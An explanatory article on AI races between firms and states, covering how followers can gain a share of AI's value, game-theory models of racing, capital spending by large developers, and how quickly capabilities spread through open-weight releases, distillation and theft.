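# AI races and demands for a share of the gains

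## What are an AI race and a share of the gains?

An AI race is a contest over artificial intelligence between firms or states in which each side gains from being ahead and so has a reason to speed up when a rival does. The leaders are frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few countries have a frontier developer. Of the 2024 AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, 64.5 percent came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide.

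Everyone other than the leaders in an AI race is a follower or a customer, and may want some of what the leaders stand to earn. A share of the gains is any part of the value from AI that reaches people other than the developer and its investors. It can be a low price, access to a model, ownership, money, or a say in decisions. People sometimes get a share without asking, such as when prices fall, and sometimes have to demand it. Whether a race makes them push harder for a share, and whether it gives them any leverage, depends largely on what the contestants are racing for.

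### Three contests with one name

People talked about an AI race before the current generation of models existed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) describes both industry laboratories competing for a limited pool of researchers and states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership. Much of the current argument is about a third kind of race, to be the first to build a system that nobody could afterwards challenge.

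In the most familiar contest, the commercial one, firms compete for customers, staff and the capital that pays for data centres. By March 2026, four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues note. But this contest has no fixed end, and a firm can lead one year, trail the next and still make money.

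In an AI race, states compete for economic and military power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a calmer view, held by people who see AI as a "standard" technological race in which a country should stay competitive for fairly ordinary strategic and economic reasons.

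Chinese policy looks closer to the calm version. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. According to the Brookings commentary, Chinese developers are racing to improve efficiency, increase adoption and put AI into cars, phones and robots. It also lists exceptions, including Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who does talk about AGI.

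The contest to build the first AGI rests on the belief that whoever controls it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against this belief. The paper uses the word "race" only for this kind of contest, because a race needs a goal that someone can reach, and so there is no such thing as a GDP race. In common usage, firms competing for customers are racing too, but the narrower definition captures what is unusual about this contest. If the belief is right, coming second is a disaster, but if it is wrong, the winner could not dominate the other countries, at least not all of them together, and they might eventually catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the same belief has driven hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and aggressive American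 export controls, and argues that its assumptions deserve more scrutiny.

In practice, people shift from one contest to another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has argued against rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. In that case, a firm with a commercial interest was using the language of a contest between states. A state that fears a rival will build the first system may also speed up purely to protect itself, which alarms the rival and leads it to speed up too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of an unbeatable system could start one.

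The kind of race affects whether others can bargain for a share of the gains. A commercial race leaves several sellers in business, so a customer can play one off against another. A race that ended in domination would leave nobody able to bargain. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, distinguishes between countries instead. He accepts that coming first matters for the United States and China, but holds that the game is "categorically different" for all other states, because they can get AI good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model.

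### Three routes to a share

In a country with a large manufacturing industry and no frontier AI developer, AI tools for design, scheduling and inspection might save factories $100 million a year. If one foreign firm sells the only adequate tools, it can charge $90 million a year. The factories will pay because they are still $10 million better off, but nearly all of the gain goes abroad.

Competition is the route that requires the least action from the country, which doesn't have to pass a law or negotiate anything. A second and third seller appear, the sellers undercut one another, and the price falls to, say, $40 million, so the factories now keep $60 million. But the country doesn't control the price, which stays low only while the sellers keep competing.

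Copying the leader takes more work. Followers can build their own models, learn from published research, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run. Brookings reports that most of China's leading models are free to download and that their makers hope to earn money from support and other paid services. Some copying happens without the leader's consent. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

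Suppose the factory country's engineers adapt an open-weight model that is somewhat worse than the best. It saves the factories $80 million and costs $30 million to run, which leaves them $50 million ahead. That is less than they gained under fierce price competition, but the open-weight model also limits what the original seller can charge. The factories won't pay more than $50 million for the better tools when the worse ones already leave them $50 million ahead. Even a lone seller therefore has to cut its price from $90 million to $50 million, so a follower can gain from having the open-weight model even if it never uses it.

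How long this works depends on how closely free models trail the best ones. Späth describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which free models catch up within months, but he qualifies this with "for now" because the leading firms are trying to stop it. A country that copies a model is still not independent, because it needs chips, data centres and electricity. Späth considers full self-sufficiency implausible for practically every state outside the United States and China. He thinks those states can realistically choose only among forms of "managed dependency".

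The remaining route is a transfer, which citizens or states obtain through law, ownership or bargaining. A government can tax AI firms or buy a stake in them. Developers can bind themselves in advance, for example with a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines whether such a promise would also make a race safer. A country can also trade something the developers need. Many parts of a digital infrastructure are so specialised that only a few manufacturers make them, according to the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). If the factory country makes one of those parts, it could offer secure supply in return for cheap access to the best models, but it has little to offer if it makes only ordinary parts that others also make.

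The routes work better together. Suppose the country taxes the foreign seller $10 million a year. While the factories have no alternative, the seller's threat to leave is serious. Once the free model is running, the factories would lose nothing if the seller left, and the seller would lose their business if it raised its price above $50 million to cover the tax. As long as serving the country costs the seller less than $40 million, it does better to stay and pay the tax. The country then collects $60 million, with $50 million going to its factories and $10 million to its treasury.

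### Why each firm speeds up

So far the race has looked good for followers. The problem is its effect on the racers, which two ideas from economics explain.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets someone make intimate images of a person without that person's consent. The harm falls on the victim and adds nothing to the developer's costs, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it.

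An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can do better by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for the participants. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) illustrate the definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop.

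The table below shows a bad one. Its payoffs come from a matrix in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out an argument for racing that they go on to reject. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Firm B goes slowly | Firm B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A speeds up** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

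A few simple assumptions produce these numbers. First place is worth 5 and second place is worth 1. If both firms move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, which is worth 3 on average. Haste by either firm makes an accident more likely, which lowers both firms' payoffs by 1.

Firm A does better by speeding up, whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly too and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 0 by going slowly and 2 by speeding up. The same is true for B, so both speed up and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both speed up.

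When A alone speeds up, B drops from 3 to 0. Two of those points are B's lost chance at the prize, which A gains. The other point is B's share of the added danger, which A imposes without compensating B. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates these two forces in a formal model of competing laboratories, calling the first the contest and the second the "hazard externality". The two forces need different remedies, because making firms pay for the danger does not change the prize.

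Being second would be nearly as good as being first if the total prize stayed at 6 but first place were worth 3.5 and second place 2.5.

| | Firm B goes slowly | Firm B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1.5, B gets 2.5 |
| **Firm A speeds up** | A gets 2.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slowly, A now does best by going slowly too, since sprinting ahead would lower its payoff from 3 to 2.5. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the gap between first and second place falls below 2, because overtaking a slow rival adds half the gap to a firm's payoff but also subtracts 1. Both firms speeding up is still an equilibrium as well, because if A expects B to speed up, A gets 2 by doing the same and only 1.5 by holding back. Each firm's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, a situation known as a stag hunt.

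That result assumes that a second hasty firm adds no damage to what the first has done. If the second firm's haste lowered both firms' payoffs by a further 1, going slowly would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Roussel and colleagues find something similar for two states in a model that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to seem for a mutual pause to be stable.

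A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, also arrives at a stag hunt, but by a different argument. In its model, restraint means that nobody builds the system, so there is no second place when both sides hold back, and the value of second place does not affect the temptation to defect. Whether a mutual halt is an equilibrium depends instead on the chance of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that chance must exceed 10 percent. A better second prize therefore helps most when restraint means going slowly. When restraint means stopping, the prize only reduces the loss to a side that stops while its rival continues.

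### Two claims to test

One claim is that rivalry spreads the gains, and the evidence offered is the factory country's falling prices and free models. Chatham House, a British research institute, sees a market forming that one or two actors will find harder to dominate, and in which smaller countries and developers may win a larger share. The public may still not gain, because a follower's new revenue may go to its investors and a price war can end with only one company left.

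The other claim is that rivalry reduces safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that go into making AI less likely to cause harm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) derives this from a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and put a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Real developers may behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on how well those measures work over the long run.

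If both claims hold, more rivals would make AI cheaper for the factory country but the race more dangerous for everybody, including the factory country. The second table suggests that spreading the gains widely could also make a race less intense, because it would matter less who comes first. Gan's model allows for both effects. Extra laboratories make each one race harder, but if all of them published their findings at once, so that none could get ahead, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

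## Why do rivals follow a leader?

A firm that has fallen behind in a race can try to catch up, or drop out and spend its money on something else. Most of the large followers in AI have kept going, including some that have never led. Much of the theory about that choice comes from economists who studied firms competing for patents in the 1980s. Governments have their own reasons to follow, some of which have little to do with profit.

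### What a firm gains by staying in

The plainest reason is the size of the expected prize. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion in the documents for its 2026 share listing. Roughly 80 percent of that is business software. The world spends only $5–6 trillion on IT and software, so Graylin, an AI investor who thinks the prize is mostly an illusion, infers that SpaceX is counting on money that now goes to office workers as wages. A firm that believes SpaceX's estimate can justify huge spending without expecting to come first, because even one percent of that market would be $285 billion.

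Fear of loss can keep a firm in the race even when it expects no gain. Suppose a search company earns $100 billion a year from advertising. If it puts AI answers above its links, people click on fewer adverts and it earns $80 billion. If it refuses, and a rival's chatbot takes its users, it earns $50 billion. The company follows its rival because it can no longer earn $100 billion either way. Google has faced a similar choice. As chatbots became popular, it added more AI to its search engine, and the popularity of that feature has made search less profitable, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

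Following can also cost less than leading. A leader may pay to try ten ideas before finding one that works, and a follower that learns which one worked can skip the other nine. Some firms wait on purpose to learn from their rivals' mistakes. Figures from Epoch AI give a rough idea of the saving. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its release in August 2025, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power for training. But it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the saving probably comes from better methods that would by then have helped OpenAI too.

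Developers also need to keep their investors and staff. Graylin reports that all the major private American laboratories are preparing to sell shares to the public, and that even they forecast no real profits for another three or four years. Until then they depend on investors' money. If investors are paying for a chance of leadership, a laboratory that falls behind may find it harder to raise more, and its researchers, who are scarce, can leave for a rival. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this affects any particular decision.

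Investors have recently put the opposite pressure on the largest listed companies. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October 2026, after reporting slower growth in advertising. It still kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects that year, The Business Times reports.

### When a follower gives up

Patents are a simple case for theory because the law gives everything to whoever finishes first. Suppose two laboratories want a patent worth $10 billion. Laboratory A has four stages of work left and laboratory B has five. Each can see the other's progress, and working faster costs more per stage. A can match any pace B sets and still finish first, with one fewer stage to pay for. B would spend money and lose, so it gives up at once. With no rival left, A slows down to whatever pace suits it.

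In 1983, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole published a model in which an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to drive a rival out of the race. Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar conclusion in 1985 for a race in which two firms take turns to move. They also let the firms value winning differently, so a firm that starts behind can still win if it values the prize enough and its rival knows this.

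This theory implies that AI should have had a leader and no followers, but it assumes the leader can see a follower catching up and respond. Fudenberg and his co-authors showed that competition survives if the follower can "leapfrog", or overtake the leader through a single discovery instead of closing the gap stage by stage. It can also survive if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower may catch up before the leader notices.

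Luck also changes the calculation. If B has a 30 percent chance of winning the $10 billion patent, staying in is worth $3 billion, and B should continue as long as finishing costs less than that. If B falls further back and its chance drops to 5 percent, staying in is worth only $500 million and B may leave. But with a prize of $1 trillion, the same 5 percent chance is worth $50 billion. In a 1987 paper on races with uncertain progress, Harris and Vickers found that the leader generally makes more effort than the follower, and that both make more effort when the gap between them is small.

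AI has the features that keep followers in a race. Developers don't publish everything they are working on, and new methods can change who leads. OpenAI had been behind Anthropic for 84 days when it released o1-mini in September 2024, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to a later edition of the index from Epoch AI, the top score rose 6.6 points that day, after rising less than 4 in the previous eighteen months. Unlike the loser of a patent race, a developer that comes second can still sell its model.

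### What the followers have done

Epoch counts 17 changes of leader in its index between February 2024 and June 2026. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before the first change. Since then, the median leader has led for about seven weeks, and none has led for 100 days.

Those figures make the contest look more open than it has been. In the later edition, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI held the top position for about four-fifths of the time between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026. Google DeepMind led twice, for 16 and 23 days, and Anthropic is the only other company to have led. Some changes are also too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 in only one of Epoch's two editions, because the models' scores are within a point of each other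 and Epoch revises scores as it adds tests.

Even so, the frequent changes of lead fit the theory reasonably well. A firm a few points behind has a real chance of taking the lead within months, and Harris and Vickers would expect a firm in that position to try hardest.

It is harder to explain why firms further back follow the leader. Meta has never led the index, and its Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, scored about the same as the leading models of seven months earlier. Thinking Machines, a start-up that entered late, released its first listed models the same month, and the better of them roughly matched GPT-5, which was then eleven months old. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has not led either. Its Grok 4, which cost about $490 million to train, finished less than a point behind the leader in July 2025.

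Some followers did leave the race. Epoch's entries for 2023 include models from Databricks, Salesforce, Stability AI and the Chinese firms Baichuan and 01.AI, but its list has none from these companies for 2025 or the first seven months of 2026. Epoch doesn't test every model, so a firm missing from the list may still be building them. But it would make sense for firms that had little money and were far behind to leave first, and for those with rich parent companies or patient investors to stay.

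Company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the four largest spenders have raised their spending plans during 2026.

| | Planned capital spending for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

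Together the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

This spending has become harder to fund. A year ago, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over from their third-quarter operations after capital spending. This year they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The same article puts SpaceX's planned investment at $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, though such a large jump calls for some caution. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion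 more than their cash flow would cover.

Much of this money pays for data centres that the companies rent to customers, so not all of it goes into racing. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48 percent in the year to the third quarter, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. A company that expected no breakthrough might still build much of this capacity.

### Why states follow

Firms mostly care about how much they earn, but states also care about how much they have compared with other states, because power is relative. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 1 percent, the first will be about 80 percent larger after thirty years. The slower country is richer than it was, but it can no longer match the other's army or bargaining power.

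Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the economists who advise the US president, asks whether AI will bring a second one. It ranks the United States first on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, China second and the European Union third. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although China's government was expected to spend about another $56 billion in 2025. The paper also cites the fall in the EU's share of world output, from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, as a warning about slow growth.

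The council deliberately leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its case for staying ahead rests on ordinary growth and would apply even if nobody ever built a system that could do everything people can. But the council doesn't settle whether a divergence is coming. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on output range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, and it cites a Microsoft finding that the best models of seven countries were within 11 months of each other. The final part of its report praises the administration's policies, so the report is probably best read as advocacy as well as economics.

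The security dilemma can draw states into a race even if they don't want to get ahead of anybody. Suppose country A builds a large data centre to defend its networks against cyberattacks. Country B can see the building but not what the machines inside are doing, and A could also use them to plan attacks. B builds a larger one to be safe. A now sees a new threat and expands again. Both have spent a great deal and feel less safe than at the start.

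AI makes the dilemma worse than it is for many weapons, because outsiders find it hard to tell civilian from military use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security. Unlike a missile silo, a data centre can serve both a hospital and an air force. American export controls may also have worsened the dilemma. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Washington can regard the rules as a precaution, but Beijing has good reason to see them as a threat to its industry and to build its own chips.

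James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. An attacker would have to find every weapon without testing the plan first, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons around at random. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall well behind in AI and still be safe from invasion. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it might still race, or even attack first.

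Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when nobody knows what a rival has, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on transparency than on speed. States in a close race usually have reasons to hide their progress, so they may well speed up without becoming more transparent.

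Countries with no hope of leading worry instead about dependence on foreign AI. If hospitals, banks and the army all run on a foreign company's models, that company or its government can raise the price, attach political conditions or switch the service off. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, reviewed about 300 publications to assess how well prepared Europe is. They found that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe had only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They conclude that, on present trends, Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation.

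Their urgency comes partly from their view that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and they accept that a much later date would call for a different policy. They mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission order a preparedness report on how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign. They don't propose that Europe race for the lead.

Efforts to escape dependence tend to end in the "managed dependency" that Späth expects. Saudi Arabia has set up its own AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres in partnership with OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU promised in its trade agreement with Washington to buy $40 billion of American AI chips.

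### Is the prize worth chasing?

Graylin thinks the firms are competing for money they will never collect. He writes that many executives and investors assume the first laboratory to build AGI will earn nearly the entire wage bill of office workers, which he puts at about $30 trillion a year worldwide. He expects competition to push prices down, so the benefit goes to the businesses that use AI and eventually to their customers. He compares today's developers with Cisco, which sold equipment for the early internet and became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Cisco's investors had been right about the internet, but its shares then fell by more than 85 percent and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

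He also cites a 2026 survey of forecasts for the American economy. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030. That is above the usual official projection of 1.7 percent, but far too little to produce a prize of tens of trillions.

One reply is that customers are already paying. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $44 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Graylin accepts the figure but expects the growth to fade as the novelty wears off. A better reply may be that firms don't need a giant prize to keep going. The search company in the earlier example follows its rivals only to avoid losing $30 billion. If the prize is an illusion, the race is wasteful, but firms would continue until they ran out of money or their investors lost patience, because they act on what they expect to earn.

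Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a different objection, which applies to states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to American factories of all kinds adopting machine tools. In the 1980s, many Americans feared Japan's lead in electronics, but the United States was better at putting computers to use across the economy. Ding thinks the most important factor in each case was a wide supply of ordinary engineers who could make the technology work in places that had not invented it.

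If Ding is right, a country could lose the race to build the best model and still gain the most from AI. Some current figures offer support for his view. Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other countries, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, although neither has a leading frontier developer. China's push for adoption is also consistent with his view. Its "AI Plus" plan aims for 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, Graylin reports.

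But his argument has limits. A country can't spread a technology that others refuse to sell it, so a state that fears being cut off still has a reason to build its own. His cases also come from technologies that took decades to spread and could not improve themselves. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, an early lead in invention might matter much more than it did with machine tools, and perhaps become permanent.

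Others argue that talking about a race helps to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict between states more likely, even if no real race was under way. One precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite pictures showed that the United States was ahead, but President Kennedy's government still built up its missile force. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applies the criticism to the United States and China. Like Chan, he finds little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and he worries that American talk of such a race could persuade it to start.

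The security dilemma gives this argument some force because it depends on beliefs about what the other side intends. A speech about winning is evidence of intention, and a cautious rival will take it seriously. But the argument explains states better than it explains firms. Google could see that chatbots threatened its search business without hearing it from a politician. An American government also can't be sure that China's plans will stay the same, and if it slowed down because it had misread them, it might not find out until it had fallen behind. Changing the language would be less risky than slowing down, and would at least stop giving the other side a reason to speed up.

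## How fast do AI capabilities spread beyond the leader?

Followers can chase a leader cheaply only if they get some of what the leader has learned. The spread of a capability through copying, purchase, publication or theft is called diffusion, and it has been quick in AI. The best open-weight models of 2026 have usually matched what the best public models could do a few months earlier. But developers don't make all their best systems public, and a country also needs chips and electricity to run a model it has downloaded.

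### What each channel passes on

AI capabilities spread fastest when a developer sells access to its model. Customers can use the model over the internet on the day of release, but they get only its answers. The model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut customers off.

An open-weight release lets users run the model privately and adapt it, and the developer can't take it back. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), but warns that nobody can monitor a model once its weights are public, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The release rarely includes the training data. Users still need chips to run the model, and they gain no right to the next one.

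Publishing a method spreads the idea, but followers still need the data and computing power to train their own model. A result can help followers even when the method isn't published. OpenAI kept most details of its first reasoning models secret, but it had shown rivals that the approach worked.

Distillation trains one model to copy another's behaviour. For example, a follower that wants a model good at tax law could send a stronger model 500,000 tax questions and train its own model to give similar answers. The new model would pick up much of the stronger model's skill at tax law, but little about subjects the follower didn't ask about or the stronger model refused to discuss. Some developers also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful to a follower.

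Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has said its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because only Anthropic has the full records of the exchanges and only Moonshot knows exactly what it trained on.

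Kimi K3's results are consistent with uneven copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested how well the model could attack software, and found it far behind the leading American models but ahead of other open ones. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation. If the American models refuse most requests to attack software, a developer copying them has few such answers to learn from. But a model that was weaker at hard tasks in general might do just as badly.

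Staff who change employers bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from crashing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which later overtook OpenAI for a time. Departing staff can't lawfully take code or model weights, and their knowledge is much less useful at a firm with few chips.

Theft can give a rival a whole model at once. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. A thief with the weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model, and would have to steal again to get the next one. Stolen documents give a rival less. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the company's AI data centres,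 but a rival with those files would still have had to build its own data centres.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on the method. The paper described how DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewarded it for getting them right. The model learned to reason for longer because that earned more rewards.

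A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. Many had seen a figure of about $5.6 million for the cost of training V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. That figure covered only the rental value of the chips for V3's official training, and left out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

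DeepSeek's paper also showed how much easier it is to copy a skill than to discover it. The company trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers, and the smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with its reward method instead. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

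R1 hurt the leaders less than investors had feared. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. It considers later Chinese models a more serious threat, because Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. American firms have also released open models since R1. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019.

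### How long followers take

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model, whose weights are private, first did what the best open model can do now. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2026, and AISI did it with tests of hacking skill. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, who used a different index whose scale stays fixed over time.

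| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |

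Edwards and Emberson took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled test results. They counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations, a generous test. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

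AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and let them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. One network required a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

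The choice of test can greatly change the measured lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML and finds that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Raschka puts the 3.1 version of that model only 71 days behind at its release, because he compares it with the first closed model to reach its score, which was much newer than GPT-4.

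Most of these figures probably make followers look closer than they are. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch's four months might be closer to eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly.

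### How prices fall

A capability also gets cheaper as it spreads. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on a broad multiple-choice exam. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024.

The price fell from $20 to $0.07 in 23 months, a factor of about 286. If it fell at a steady rate, it dropped about 22 percent a month, and work that cost $100 at the start of a year would have cost about $5 at the end.

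A model with a lower price per token can still cost buyers more for the same finished work, because some models need many more tokens than others. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and needs one million to finish a job, while another costs $5 per million and needs three million. The job costs $10 with the first model and $15 with the second.

AISI's figures show the same problem in real models. AISI compared each open model with an older closed model of similar ability on the short hacking tasks.

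| | 100 million tokens in a simulated network | One completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |

DeepSeek's model was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but only about 45 times cheaper per task. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token and 2.5 times cheaper per task. Token prices alone therefore overstate the savings from DeepSeek's model and understate those from GLM-5.2. The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they leave out hard tasks where a cheap model might fail and waste the buyer's money.

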